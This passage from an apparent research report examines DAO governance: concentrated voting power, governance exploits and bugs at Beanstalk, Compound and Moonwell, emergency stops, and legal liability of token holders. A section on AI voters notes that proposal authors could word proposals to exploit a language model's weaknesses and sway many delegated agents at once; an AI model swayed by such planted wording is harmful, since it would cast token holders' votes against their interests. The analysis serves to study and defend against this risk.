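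Those who do vote have very unequal power. Messias and colleagues found that ten voters held 57.86 per cent of the voting power at Compound and 44.72 per cent at Uniswap, a large exchange protocol. At Compound, proposals needed an average of 2.84 voters to reach half the votes. On average, 89 per cent of votes were in favour, so this doesn't prove that three people overruled everyone else. One voter may also be a delegate who represents many token holders.

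*On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence, covering 48 active public DAOs on Ethereum, chosen for the size of their treasuries, with token data from 1 September 2025. In 39 of them, the ten largest token holders had more than half of the voting power. The study counts each address as a holder, so one person could control several of them. The sample also provides little evidence about small DAOs.

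Pahari and colleagues blame part of the concentration on rules that DAOs adopted for good reasons. In the 36 DAOs that require holders to register before voting, only 21 per cent of eligible tokens were registered on average. Many of the unregistered tokens were held in exchanges and lending protocols, which usually can't or don't vote on their customers' behalf.

Some DAOs require voters to lock up their tokens, which deters people from buying votes and selling them the next day. Pahari and colleagues found no DAO with this rule that had suffered such an attack. But at Curve, where the maximum voting power requires a four-year lock, many holders use an intermediary that locks the tokens for them and keeps the votes. One of these, Convex, has 53 per cent of Curve's voting power. Locking also does little to stop owners who are willing to hold their tokens for a long time from abusing their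 votes. Messias and colleagues describe a large holder at Balancer, which requires locking, who voted for measures that benefited him at the protocol's expense.

Small holders have good reasons not to vote. Messias and colleagues found that casting a vote at Compound cost $7.88 on average in transaction fees, and once as much as $294.02. Someone with $300 of COMP would spend 2.6 per cent of her holding on the average fee, to cast about one vote in a million. The time she would need to read the code is worth far more than the fee.

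### Decisions that a few people make

A protocol's designers may reserve a decision for token holders because they don't trust software to make it. This keeps the decision with people, but if three holders can decide the result, their interests may be very different from the depositors'. Messias and colleagues give the example of Alameda Research, a trading firm that later collapsed with the exchange FTX. Alameda made three proposals at Compound to let people borrow against wrapped bitcoin, a token that represents bitcoin on Ethereum, and one passed. Alameda was one of the token's largest issuers and had borrowed heavily, so it may have gained from the change.

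Control can also be cheap compared with the money at stake. In autumn 2021, Compound had $18.5 billion of deposits, and a proposal needed 400,000 votes to pass. At the time, 168,000 COMP were worth about $50 million, so those votes would have cost about $119 million at that price. Buying them would have pushed up the price, and other holders could have opposed the proposal, but only if they noticed it and voted.

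It can be unclear whose decision a vote is when an exchange holds tokens for its customers. Binance, the largest crypto exchange, has more of Lido's voting token, LDO, than any other holder, and much of it presumably belongs to customers. According to Pahari and colleagues, Binance could guarantee the outcome of Lido's votes. It would only need more LDO than everyone voting on the other side, which can be less than half of all LDO. When Binance registered to vote at Uniswap in 2022, a public outcry led it to withdraw and call the registration a mistake.

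Pahari and colleagues propose letting exchanges divide their votes among customers in proportion to each customer's holdings. Many more people could then vote, although most might not. Dual Governance addresses the conflict more directly because it gives power to the people whose ether is at risk, even if they own no governance tokens.

### Beanstalk, April 2022

Votes at Beanstalk, a stablecoin protocol on Ethereum, normally lasted about a week. An emergency rule allowed a two-thirds majority to execute a proposal once it was a day old. On 16 April 2022, an attacker submitted a proposal that would transfer the protocol's assets to him.

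The next day the attacker borrowed about $1 billion through flash loans, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single blockchain transaction. He deposited the money in Beanstalk to get more than two-thirds of the votes, approved and executed his own proposal, and repaid the loans. Beanstalk estimated that he stole about $77 million of users' assets. Reports of a roughly $180 million loss also include Beanstalk's own tokens, which became almost worthless.

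Beanstalk's one-day delay came before the vote. Anyone who looked at the proposal that day would have seen almost no support for it. If the contract had recorded voting power a day earlier, as Compound's does, the borrowed money would have been useless. OpenZeppelin, a security company whose code many DAOs use for voting, warns in its documentation about attackers who borrow tokens, vote and return them.

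### Compound, September 2021

On 29 September 2021, Compound executed Proposal 62, which token holders had approved by 729,781 votes to none. The proposal changed how the protocol rewarded its users with COMP, but a bug in the new code let some of them claim far too much.

Within hours, a developer submitted Proposal 63 to switch off the rewards temporarily. It passed, but he cancelled it on 6 October because it would have broken other applications that claimed rewards automatically. Proposal 64 fixed the bug on 8 October, nine days after the bug appeared. Any change takes at least a week, so somebody must have submitted the fix by about 1 October. Most of the delay therefore came from the procedure.

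Compound Digest reported on 14 October that users had returned 163,000 of the wrongly claimed COMP and kept about 200,000, while another 130,000 had been at risk but stayed in the contract. Tally valued the missing tokens at around $60 million. Its higher figure of up to $140 million also includes tokens that users returned or never claimed.

A quicker repair could have prevented perhaps half of the wrongful claims. According to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*, users had claimed as much as 168,000 COMP within hours, before anyone could reasonably have written and tested a fix. They claimed the remaining 195,000 or so of the eventual 363,000 COMP over the following days.

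### Moonwell, February 2026

Moonwell, a lending protocol on the Base and Optimism networks, made a similar mistake on 15 February 2026 when it executed a proposal that changed several of its price feeds, including the one for cbETH, Coinbase's staked-ether token. One cbETH was worth about 1.12 ether, or roughly $2,200. The new feed did not multiply the ether value by the price of ether in dollars, so it reported a price of $1.12.

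Suppose a borrower had deposited one cbETH, worth $2,200, and owed $1,000. If the protocol priced the token at $1.12 and gave liquidators a 10 per cent bonus, a bot could repay $1.12 / 1.10, or about $1.02, of the debt and take the token. The borrower would lose her collateral and still owe almost $999. She would have no reason to repay it, so the pool would have a bad debt.

According to Rekt's anonymous account, *Moonwell*, Moonwell's risk manager then noticed the wrong price and cut the borrowing cap within four minutes. It could do so without a vote, much like Aave's risk stewards, but the lower cap only stopped new loans. Liquidations continued because correcting the price feed required another vote.

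The correction took about five days. CoinDesk (2026) describes this as a vote and a five-day timelock, but the five days probably cover the whole process. Moonwell had earlier described the process as three days of voting, a 24-hour timelock, and then a step to carry the decision to other networks.

Moonwell was left with $1.78 million of bad debt, separate from the borrowers' losses. According to MEXC, Moonwell's recovery plan covered about 181 borrowers with net losses of about $2.68 million. It offered them $310,000 immediately and the rest over 12 months from future income. Neither total shows how much of the damage happened after the first four minutes, so it is hard to say how much a faster correction would have saved.

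### Faster repairs without another Beanstalk

| | Beanstalk | Compound | Moonwell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support in the vote | More than two-thirds, with borrowed money | 729,781 to 0 | 99.1% |
| Wait between vote and execution | None | 2 days | About a day, plus the cross-network step |
| Time needed for a repair | Too late for one | 9 days | About 5 days |

In its article on the Compound bug, Tally suggested a faster type of proposal that would need a higher share of the votes. Beanstalk had an emergency rule of this kind, and it failed six months later because a high threshold doesn't stop an attacker who can borrow enough votes to meet it.

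A safer option is to let a DAO quickly undo a recent change but not make a new one. A Compound forum member proposed such a rollback after the 2021 bug. At Moonwell, it could have restored the old price feed within minutes. An attacker who misused it could bring back only a version the protocol had run a few days earlier. That might still be harmful if the change had fixed a serious bug. Restoring old code also doesn't always restore data that the new code altered.

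Also, a rollback helps only when a recent change caused the problem. In August 2026 an attacker manipulated the price of a thinly traded token on Moonwell and took about $8.7 million, according to security firms cited in The Block's *Moonwell investigates lending market issue on Base* (2026). In response, Moonwell blocked new borrowing in that market.

### Whether AI wrote Moonwell's faulty code

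Many people blamed AI for the February error because the record of the code change listed Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, as a co-author. There is good evidence that AI helped with the change, but not that it wrote the faulty part. Rekt lists Claude's contributions, which were mostly error checks and tidying, and the missing multiplication isn't among them. Rekt later claims in the same article that "the AI made the error", which doesn't follow from its list.

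One of Claude's contributions was a test that the reported price was greater than zero, which the incorrect price of $1.12 passed. Comparing it with the previous price would have caught the error. According to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*, the auditor who first blamed Claude later said that even senior developers could have made the same mistake. He still faulted Moonwell for not testing enough.

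GitHub's Copilot, another AI tool, had reviewed the code and left four comments, none of them about the missing step. Human reviewers missed it too, and 99.1 per cent of the votes were in favour. Most voters probably assumed somebody else had checked the code, which is reasonable for any one voter but makes the vote a weak safety check.

### AI systems that vote

An AI system could at least read every proposal, which few token holders do. Capponi and colleagues built such a system, called DAO-AI, and tested it on past votes at eight DAOs, including Aave, Uniswap and Lido, but it cast no real votes.

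The system starts with a link to a proposal. Four tools then collect the proposal's text and the votes so far, the forum discussion, the pattern of voting over time, and market data on the protocol. The system gives this material to a language model, GPT-4o mini, and instructs it to choose the option that will most help the organisation's long-term growth. The model returns one choice and a written reason.

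DAO-AI's choice matched the final result in 92.5 per cent of cases. People who had voted at least five times matched it 76.6 per cent of the time on average. But most of the proposals were easy to predict:

| Type of proposal | Number | DAO-AI matched the result | Human voters matched it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, calls for a change | 2,553 | 99.1% | 94.3% |
| Yes or no, no change | 398 | 63.7% | 61.2% |
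| Several options, calls for a change | 360 | 89.1% | 83.3% |
| Several options, no change | 71 | 35.7% | 42.1% |

Three-quarters of the proposals fall in the first row, where agreeing with nearly everything gives a high score. The human figures in the table work out to an average of about 88 per cent across all proposals, so the system's advantage is much smaller than it appears from the headline numbers.

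Capponi and colleagues looked separately at 156 contested proposals, in which the winning option had at most 60 per cent of the voting power. DAO-AI matched the result in 54.2 per cent of them. Among the contested yes-or-no proposals, the rate was 58.1 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval about 49 to 67), so the system may have done no better than a coin toss.

In the first test, DAO-AI had access to the votes cast so far. It still matched 91.7 per cent of the results in a second test without the current votes or discussion, so copying the leading option explains little of its score. Its training data may have included information about some of the older votes, which would have made both tests easier.

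Agreement with past results is a poor measure of judgement. Voters approved Compound's Proposal 62 and Moonwell's new price feeds, both of which had bugs, so an AI that found the bugs and voted against both would have scored zero out of two. An AI also scores higher by agreeing with whoever owns the most tokens. In the contested votes, an average of 66.8 per cent of voters made the same choice as DAO-AI, but they had only 45.3 per cent of the voting power.

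Capponi and colleagues also checked whether the price of the protocol's token rose around the vote. For yes-or-no proposals that called for a change, it rose in 45.9 per cent of cases after the option DAO-AI chose and in 45.7 per cent after the option that won. They conclude that the system's choices are economically valid, but these figures show only that the choices were about as good as the DAO's own, by a measure that depends heavily on the general market. A price change over a few days also can't reveal a bug that nobody has found.

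Researchers could build a better test by mixing old proposals that later caused losses with many harmless ones, similar to planting errors for payment reviewers. They would give the system only what voters could have known at the time. They should include each proposal's actual code, because a summary of Proposal 62 would have looked fine.

AI voters would also create new risks. Whoever submits a proposal writes much of what the AI reads, and could word it to exploit the model's weaknesses. If thousands of small holders delegate their votes to agents that use the same model, wording that works on one agent could win all of those votes.

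An AI system might be more useful as an objector under a scheme like Easy Track. It could read every motion, including those that all human holders ignore, and a mistaken objection would usually lead only to an ordinary vote. If it wrongly objected to 2 per cent of 200 motions a year, token holders would have to vote four extra times a year. An attacker with access to the same model could still rewrite a bad motion until the system stopped objecting, so people would still need to read some motions themselves.

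## Emergency stops

At Moonwell, stopping new loans against the mispriced token took four minutes, while correcting the price took about five days. An emergency stop is meant for the period when something has gone wrong but nobody can fix it yet.

### What a stop can cover

Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, sort emergency powers on blockchains by how much they halt and who may use them. Their examples range from a whole network to single accounts:

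| What stops | Example | Who ordered it |
|---|---|---|
| A network | Berachain stopped processing transactions, November 2025 | The validators, who run the network |
| An asset | Tether froze $182 million of its stablecoin linked to Venezuela's state oil company, January 2026 | The issuer |
| A protocol | Radiant Capital paused on three networks, October 2024 | A council of its DAO |
| One function | Rari paused borrowing after an $80 million theft, April 2022 | Administrators with a key |
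| Single accounts | Flow restricted 1,060 addresses after an attacker created counterfeit tokens, December 2025 | Validators and a governance council |

An emergency stop helps only if it covers the function that fails. Compound has a "pause guardian", a multisig of four to six people chosen by the community. According to *When is a DAO Decentralized?* (2023), they can pause deposits, borrowing, liquidations and transfers of deposit tokens. Reward claims aren't on that list, so the guardian could not have stopped the faulty payouts of September 2021.

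Designers also have to decide how a stop ends. If it lasts until somebody lifts it, a lost key or a deadlocked council could freeze users' money indefinitely. A stop that expires automatically avoids this but may end too early. A three-day pause at Compound would end before a repair could pass through the week-long voting procedure, and the protocol would restart with the fault still in it.

The owner of a single AI agent can usually stop it by cancelling its key. That prevents new transactions but leaves the agent's existing positions open. The agent that borrowed repeatedly against its ether in the earlier example would leave a debt of about $102,500. Before cancelling the key, the owner should know who will manage or repay that debt.

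### The cost of each minute

If a fault or theft causes losses at a steady rate, a simple formula gives the total:

loss = loss rate × (detection time + decision time + execution time)

Detection ends when somebody notices the problem, decision when somebody with the authority orders a stop, and execution when the stop takes effect.

The American broker Knight Capital shows how expensive the decision can be. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set out the facts in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight had installed new code on its order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers, and old code there no longer counted the shares it had already traded. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, that server kept sending orders for customers whose orders Knight had already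 filled. From 212 customer orders, it made some four million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost over $460 million, or

460 / 45 ≈ $10.2 million a minute.

Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails about the error before trading began, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. At the open, senior staff saw large positions building up. The firm had no procedure for halting the router, so its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then began producing the same error.

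The order doesn't divide the 45 minutes into detection, decision and execution. At the average rate of loss, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. The loss might have been even lower, because the failed repair made the problem worse. The router carried at least 1 per cent of all trading in listed American shares, so disconnecting it would have inconvenienced many customers, but it would almost certainly have cost less than the $10 million a minute lost by leaving it connected.

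An automatic stop could have acted much sooner. The account that collected the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. By the end, Knight had bought or sold short $6.65 billion of shares it didn't want, an average of about $2.5 million a second. If the router had enforced the limit, it might have stopped within a second or so. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in another trading group.

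The SEC's market access rule, which applied to Knight from July 2011, requires more than human monitoring. Brokers with access to an exchange must have controls that block orders exceeding pre-set credit or capital limits, for each customer and for the firm as a whole. The controls must also block orders that have the wrong price or size or appear to be duplicates. The broker must describe its controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

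The SEC also found that Knight should have given its technicians clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) called it the agency's first enforcement action under the rule.

### Automatic triggers and human orders

Early DeFi protocols were slow to pause when attacked. *SoK: Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Attacks* (2022) found that 87 of 183 attacked protocols could pause. Of these, 51 paused within 48 hours, and only one within the first hour.

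Elem and Talmon report much shorter times for 52 well-documented interventions. The median was about 30 minutes where a fixed set of key holders could act and 60 to 90 minutes for a council, while votes took days or weeks. These figures don't prove that protocols have become faster, because the earlier study included protocols that never paused, while Elem and Talmon chose cases in which somebody intervened. They also measure from the first credible alert, which can come long after the theft. When the Ronin bridge lost $625 million in 2022, nobody noticed for six days.

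Councils in the sample were slower than key holders but contained losses more successfully, with a rate of 54 per cent against 38. This is weak evidence for councils, because there were only nine council cases and the two groups may have faced different kinds of attack.

A person can't interrupt an attack that happens within a single transaction, as the Beanstalk attack did. Elem and Talmon suggest that protocols exposed to flash loans need the fastest type of authority, but a key holder who responds in 30 minutes, or even in one, would be too late to stop the first theft and could only prevent the next.

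A check before execution can prevent the first. Elem and Talmon describe the Phylax Credible Layer, which lets a protocol define results that should never occur. The operator that orders a network's transactions simulates each one and drops any that would produce a forbidden result. For example, a rule could forbid any single transaction from making a healthy account open to liquidation. Such a rule could have blocked the Aave update of March 2026, if it covered changes to price settings.

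Elem and Talmon's claim that this method has no false positives by construction is true only in the sense that the software enforces the rule exactly. In a real crash, an honest price update can also expose healthy accounts to liquidation. Blocking those updates would keep an outdated price in place, so the rule's author has to decide which transactions to exempt.

Another option is to limit how fast money can leave, which reduces losses even if the response is no faster. If a pool with $100 million of deposits allows only $5 million of withdrawals an hour, a thief can take at most $10 million in two hours. The limit would also make depositors wait for their money during a panic.

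Automatic stops are worth having if they save more than their false alarms cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a protocol has a 10 per cent chance of an attack each year. People take 30 minutes to stop it and a program takes one, and each false alarm costs $50,000 in lost business and compensation. If an attack costs $1 million a minute, the program saves an average of

0.10 × 29 × $1 million = $2.9 million a year,

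which would cover 58 false alarms. At $50,000 a minute it saves only $145,000 a year, so a third false alarm would make it a bad investment. A protocol can reduce the cost of each alarm by letting the program impose only a short pause, such as an hour, which people then extend or lift.

### Balancer, November 2025

Balancer is an exchange protocol whose users trade against pools of tokens. On 3 November 2025, an attacker exploited a tiny rounding error in some of its older pools, repeating small trades dozens of times in one transaction until the error became large.

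According to Rekt's *Balancer* (2025), the monitoring company Hypernative detected abnormal trades at 07:46 UTC. Its emergency controls triggered within 20 minutes, and a minute later Balancer had paused every v6 pool it still could. The older v5 pools, which were also affected, kept running because Balancer's power to pause them had expired. Balancer had designed this power to expire to assure users that nobody could interfere with the pools forever. FXStreet (2025) quoted Balancer as saying that many of the pools were "outside the pause window".

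About 35 minutes after the first detection, the security firm PeckShield counted $70.8 million stolen. The money left in large bursts, so the average of $2 million a minute is misleading. According to BlockSec, the attacker carried out the exploit in one transaction, without taking an obvious profit, and withdrew the money in another. A stop between the two might have trapped the money, but only if someone had recognised the first transaction as an attack.

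A pause was more useful against the copycat attacks that followed. The attacker's code was visible on the blockchain, and the first imitator used it 53 minutes after the original attack. By then the v6 pools had been safe for half an hour. BlockSec says that Balancer's inability to pause some pools made the loss worse and allowed many later attacks.

Estimates of the total loss differ. PeckShield's count reached $128.6 million. AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack* cites Balancer's post-mortem as saying that the protocol and its helpers protected or recovered $45.7 million of $121.1 million. Elem and Talmon, citing the same post-mortem, put the theft at $94.8 million, so the totals probably cover different sets of pools or networks.

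The $45.7 million is also a poor measure of what the pause saved. StakeWise, a staking protocol, cancelled about $20.7 million of stolen tokens and issued new ones. Validators of Berachain, whose exchange used Balancer's code, halted the entire network about two hours into the attack and then changed its software to recover another $12.9 million. Rekt's list of recoveries, which totals $38.4 million, has no entry for the paused pools. The pause may have protected a lot of money that such a list omits because it was never stolen.

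The network Sonic used a more precise stop, which partly failed. It froze the suspected attacker's addresses within two hours, but the attacker had signed permissions that let another address move the tokens. According to Elem and Talmon, 78.5 per cent of the funds were lost as a result.

Elem and Talmon recommend that a power to pause expire only after security milestones, such as a mathematical proof that the code is correct or a long period without serious bug reports. This is better than a fixed date, but it might not have saved Balancer's older pools. They had run for years with a programme that paid people to report bugs, and in 2022 a security firm had proved that related pools would stay solvent, but the proof did not cover rounding. The Cryptonomist (2026) reports that Balancer has since given new pools extended pause powers in partnership with Hypernative.

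### Arbitrum and the KelpDAO theft, April 2026

On 18 April 2026, thieves took about 116,500 rsETH, worth $292 million, from KelpDAO, which issues that token to people who stake ether. They used the tokens as collateral to borrow ether on Aave, according to BeInCrypto's *Arbitrum Security Council Blocks KelpDAO Hacker From 30,766 ETH*. Some of the proceeds ended up on Arbitrum, a network linked to Ethereum.

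Arbitrum has a twelve-member Security Council that can change the network's core contracts without a vote if nine members sign. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how the council moved 30,766 ether from a thief's address to one from which only a later governance action can release it. The council temporarily replaced the contract that carries messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum with a version that let it send a transaction as if from the thief's address. It replaced the contract, moved the ether and restored the old contract in one indivisible operation.

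The freeze came more than two days after the theft and secured about $71.1 million, or 24 per cent of the stolen value. It must have happened at 11:26 p.m. New York time on 20 April, the date in Arbitrum's public announcement. The council's notice gives the date as 21 April, but The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared at 12:26 a.m. that day.

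That response would have been far too slow for Knight or Balancer. The loss-rate formula doesn't apply to this kind of freeze, because the theft is already over. The council had to act before the thief moved the money, and it was lucky that 30,766 ether were still in place. It also needed time to identify the owner. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* reports that Arbitrum said it had acted with input from law enforcement about the thief's identity.

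Most replies on Arbitrum's forum supported the freeze, but several objected to the council's power to impose it. One member pointed out that the council had shown it could impersonate any address that uses this route to Arbitrum, and asked what would prevent it from doing so for another purpose. Others noted that Arbitrum had published no criteria for such an action, and asked whether the authorities had requested this one. They wanted written rules on when the council may bypass a vote, and a compulsory report afterwards.

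One supporter replied that the council had acted within a narrow scope. It had, but it chose that scope itself. The contracts did not limit it to stolen money, so users had to rely on at least four of the twelve members to refuse an improper request. Published criteria would make abuse easier to recognise, but users would still depend on those members. A contract that let the council freeze funds for 30 days but not send them elsewhere would limit its power, provided the council also gave up its ability to replace that contract immediately.

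### What a stop can break

In the first section's example, a woman owed $21,000 against 10 ether and faced liquidation if the price of ether fell to $2,625. Suppose her protocol pauses everything while ether is at $2,800, and the price falls to $2,500 before the protocol restarts. She could have kept the loan safe by repaying $1,000, but the pause prevented her. When the pause ends, a liquidator's bot will probably act before she does, costing her about $1,105.

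Leaving liquidations off for longer would protect her at the depositors' expense. Liquidators can recover the whole debt only while ether is above about $2,211. At $2,000, all her collateral would bring in $19,000 after the liquidator's 5 per cent discount, and the pool would lose $2,000. A better solution is to reopen repayments and collateral deposits a few hours before liquidations, as long as the price hasn't fallen too far.

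*Axient* (2026), a design for a market in leveraged bets on events, classifies every function in advance by whether it increases or reduces risk. In an emergency, a guardian can block all the functions that increase risk across the protocol at once, while traders can still use those that reduce it. This suits a market crash better than a theft, because a withdrawal reduces an honest depositor's risk but is also how a thief takes the money, and a contract can't always distinguish the two kinds of withdrawal.

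A stop can also separate the two halves of a hedge. Suppose a firm holds 100 ether in a protocol and has bet against ether on a separate exchange, so that gains on one side cancel losses on the other. The protocol pauses and ether rises from $3,000 to $3,450. The firm has lost $45,000 on its bet and gained as much on its ether, but it can't move the ether to the exchange as collateral. If the exchange closes the bet, the firm is unprotected when the price falls again. *Axient* addresses a related problem by not counting an order as protection after the start of a pause that would cancel it.

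Elem and Talmon's model counts the disruption from a stop once, however long the stop lasts, on the grounds that a three-hour pause is not three times as harmful as a one-hour pause. That may be true of damage to a protocol's reputation. For the borrower and the hedged firm, though, each extra hour gives prices more time to move, so a model that ignores duration will underestimate the harm of long stops.

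People may also trigger a stop on purpose. If a protocol automatically suspends liquidations when a token falls 10 per cent in an hour, a borrower close to liquidation may sell enough of the token to turn an 8 per cent fall into a 10 per cent one. Sky has retired a module that let token holders shut down the whole protocol and return the collateral. Elem and Talmon cite the module as an example of how hard such powers are to maintain, given the risk of malicious use and the effort of unwinding everyone's positions.

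### Easy to stop, hard to restart

Many protocols let a few people stop something quickly but require wider approval to restart it, usually because a mistaken restart could let a thief continue, which is worse than losing a few hours of business to a mistaken stop. The Sui network used a similar division in May 2025, after thieves stole $220 million from the exchange Cetus. Validators froze $162 million by refusing transactions from two addresses. A vote then authorised its recovery, with 90.9 per cent of the voting stake in favour.

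A low threshold also makes a stop easier to abuse. In the earlier multisig example, the chance that a thief would get at least one of the five keys in a year was 23 per cent. If any one key can stop the protocol, a thief with one key can stop it too. This is tolerable if the stop only blocks new loans, but much less so if it freezes all withdrawals.

The arrangement works badly when stopping is the critical decision. If liquidations are suspended in a falling market and restarting them takes a week-long vote, the pool could be left with large unpaid debts, so the people who ordered the stop should be able to end it within hours. Sky's shutdown was a more extreme case because the protocol could not be restarted, and an easy trigger would have let a small group close it permanently.

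If a council froze an innocent trader's ether and only a vote could release it, she would have to persuade thousands of strangers, most of whom never vote. The freeze could instead lapse unless token holders confirmed it, but then low turnout could let a thief get the money back. Arbitrum's requirement of nine signatures out of twelve is a partial safeguard because it makes a freeze difficult to impose.

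The number of people needed for a stop should therefore depend on the most it could cost before somebody can reverse it, as with any other critical decision:

| Stop | Main danger | Who should order it | How it should end |
|---|---|---|---|
| New loans | Lost business | One key holder or a program | Several key holders agree |
| All withdrawals | Depositors can't reach their money | Several key holders | It lapses after a fixed period unless a vote renews it |
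| Liquidations | Unpaid debts | Several key holders | The same people end it within hours, after borrowers have had time to repay |
| One person's funds | An innocent owner loses access | A large majority of a council | A vote by a fixed deadline, with a chance for the owner to respond |
| Permanent shutdown | Nobody can undo it | A full vote and a waiting period | It can't |

Expiry dates help only if people treat each renewal as a real decision. Elem and Talmon cite Israel, which declared a state of emergency in 1948 and has renewed it repeatedly since, partly because other laws came to depend on it.

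## Legal responsibility when control is shared

People who can stop a protocol or freeze its funds may later have to explain in court how they used that power, or why they didn't. Responsibility is harder to assign for a loss like Aave's in March 2026, when software made the harmful update, token holders had set its limits and a contractor ran the model. Bank customers in that position would claim against the bank, but in a DAO responsibility may fall on the token holders, the developers, the contractor or nobody.

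### Managers and contractors at a bank

If a bank's software sends a customer's money to the wrong account, the customer claims it back from the bank, because the software has no money and no legal duties. The bank may then claim against the software's supplier under their contract.

Some countries also hold individual managers responsible. British banks must assign each important area to a named senior manager, and regulators can fine a manager who didn't take reasonable steps to prevent a breach there. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system that a sister company had built and ran. The system failed, and many of TSB's 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they also fined its former chief information officer £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised the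 supplier properly.

The contractor's failure therefore became a question of how well one manager had checked the contractor. The rule doesn't make managers liable for every fault. A manager who had tested a supplier's model and kept the results would have a much better defence than one who had only signed a policy.

### Ooki DAO and its voters

The company bZeroX built a protocol for leveraged trading and handed control of it to Ooki DAO in 2021. According to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, the company's founders told users that the transfer would make the protocol "enforcement-proof". In September 2022 the CFTC settled with the company and its founders for $250,000 and sued the DAO for the same violations, including running an illegal trading platform.

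The CFTC sued a DAO that had no legal form by calling it an unincorporated association, a group of people who join for a common purpose without a charter. Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO with Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem* quotes the agency's argument that anyone who votes tokens to affect a result has voluntarily joined the group. Under this theory, even voting against an illegal product makes a token holder a member, while a holder who never votes may not be one.

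The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that Ooki DAO was an unincorporated association. The court considered briefs from four outside parties, but the DAO never appeared. A lawyer quoted in Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* said that anyone who defended it might have been identified as a member and become personally liable.

In June 2023 the court entered a default judgment against the Ooki DAO, which a court can do when the defendant doesn't respond. It held that the DAO was a "person" under the Commodity Exchange Act and had broken the law. The court ordered the DAO to pay $643,542 and permanently banned it from trading, according to Crowdfund Insider's *CFTC Claims Precedent Setting Legal Victory in Ooki DAO Litigation*. The CFTC called the decision precedent-setting, as quoted in Baker McKenzie's *Court Holds DAO May Be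 Sued as Person* (2023). Its weight as a precedent is limited, though, because no member of the DAO argued the other side. The judgment was against the DAO alone and didn't settle whether any individual voter would have to pay.

Users of the same protocol had sued over a theft more like the losses described earlier. In November 2021 a thief tricked a developer into giving up keys and stole about $55 million. According to Fenwick's *The Legal Landscape for DAOs*, a federal court in San Diego found that holders of the governance token could be members of a general partnership. This ruling was also preliminary and based on what the users had alleged.

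### Lido's investors as possible partners

Andrew Samuels bought LDO, Lido's governance token, on an exchange and lost money. In December 2023 he sued Lido DAO and four investment firms, claiming that LDO was an unregistered security. In November 2024 a federal judge in California allowed most of the case to continue. The Defiant's *California Rules Governance Participants Are Liable for Lido DAO's Actions* reports that under California law, people who carry on a business for profit as co-owners form a partnership even if they never meant to.

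The judge found it plausible that three of the firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, were partners because they had meaningfully taken part in Lido's governance. He dismissed the claim against the fourth, Robot Ventures, because the complaint didn't allege that it had taken part. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2025) stresses that a final decision on the partnership would require a full record of evidence. No later ruling appears to have settled the question.

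Each member of a general partnership, including a firm, can be liable for all of the partnership's debts. Suppose a DAO owes its users $10 million and a court finds that 40 voters were partners. Equal shares would be $250,000 each, but if the users can identify only two of the 40, they can demand the whole amount from those two.

Miles Jennings, general counsel of Andreessen Horowitz's crypto business, warned that even posting in a forum could make someone liable. His firm was a defendant, and his warning goes well beyond the ruling, which concerned large investors accused of helping to run the business. But the different result for Robot Ventures gives investors a reason not to vote. If careful holders stop voting, turnout will fall even lower, and control will pass to people who are less worried about lawsuits or harder to find.

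Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes* also raises the concern that people who buy tokens later might take on the DAO's old debts. California law limits this risk, because a new partner isn't personally liable for debts from before joining. The blog proposes that DAOs form a proper legal entity. Wyoming has offered one designed for DAOs since 2024.

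A legal entity protects its voting members by limiting what harmed users can recover. If the entity has $5 million and owes users $50 million, the users get ten cents on the dollar and normally can't claim the rest from the members.

### Aave's refund without a finding of fault

Developers and contractors are not easy to hold liable either. In 2023 a federal judge in New York dismissed a claim against Uniswap's developers over scam tokens that other people had sold through the protocol, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the federal claims in 2025. Because that case concerned misuse by outsiders, it offers little guidance on liability for faults in a developer's own work. A borrower who lost ether on Aave would face a different problem in suing Chaos Labs, because she had no contract with the firm and courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages for carelessness that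 causes purely financial loss.

The 34 borrowers didn't have to test this in court, because the DAO's service providers quickly agreed to seek a refund for them. TokenLogic (2026), in *wstETH CAPO Oracle Incident User Reimbursement*, blamed a "protocol-level configuration error" and named no firm. Chaos Labs had accepted responsibility as the model's operator without promising to pay, and BeInCrypto reported at the time that nobody knew whether it would contribute.

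TokenLogic's total rose slightly to 513.19 ether, including a goodwill allowance of one ether. BGD Labs later persuaded one of the profiting traders to return 41.62 ether. That left the treasury to pay 316.94 ether, or 62 per cent of the refund, so token holders would bear most of the cost.

One forum member supported the refund but objected that contractors have no financial reason to check their work if the treasury always pays for their mistakes. He asked who had approved the faulty settings, and asked for a commitment that the responsible firm would repay the DAO, if necessary through deductions from its fees. Another member asked why the proposal was skipping the usual stage before a binding vote.

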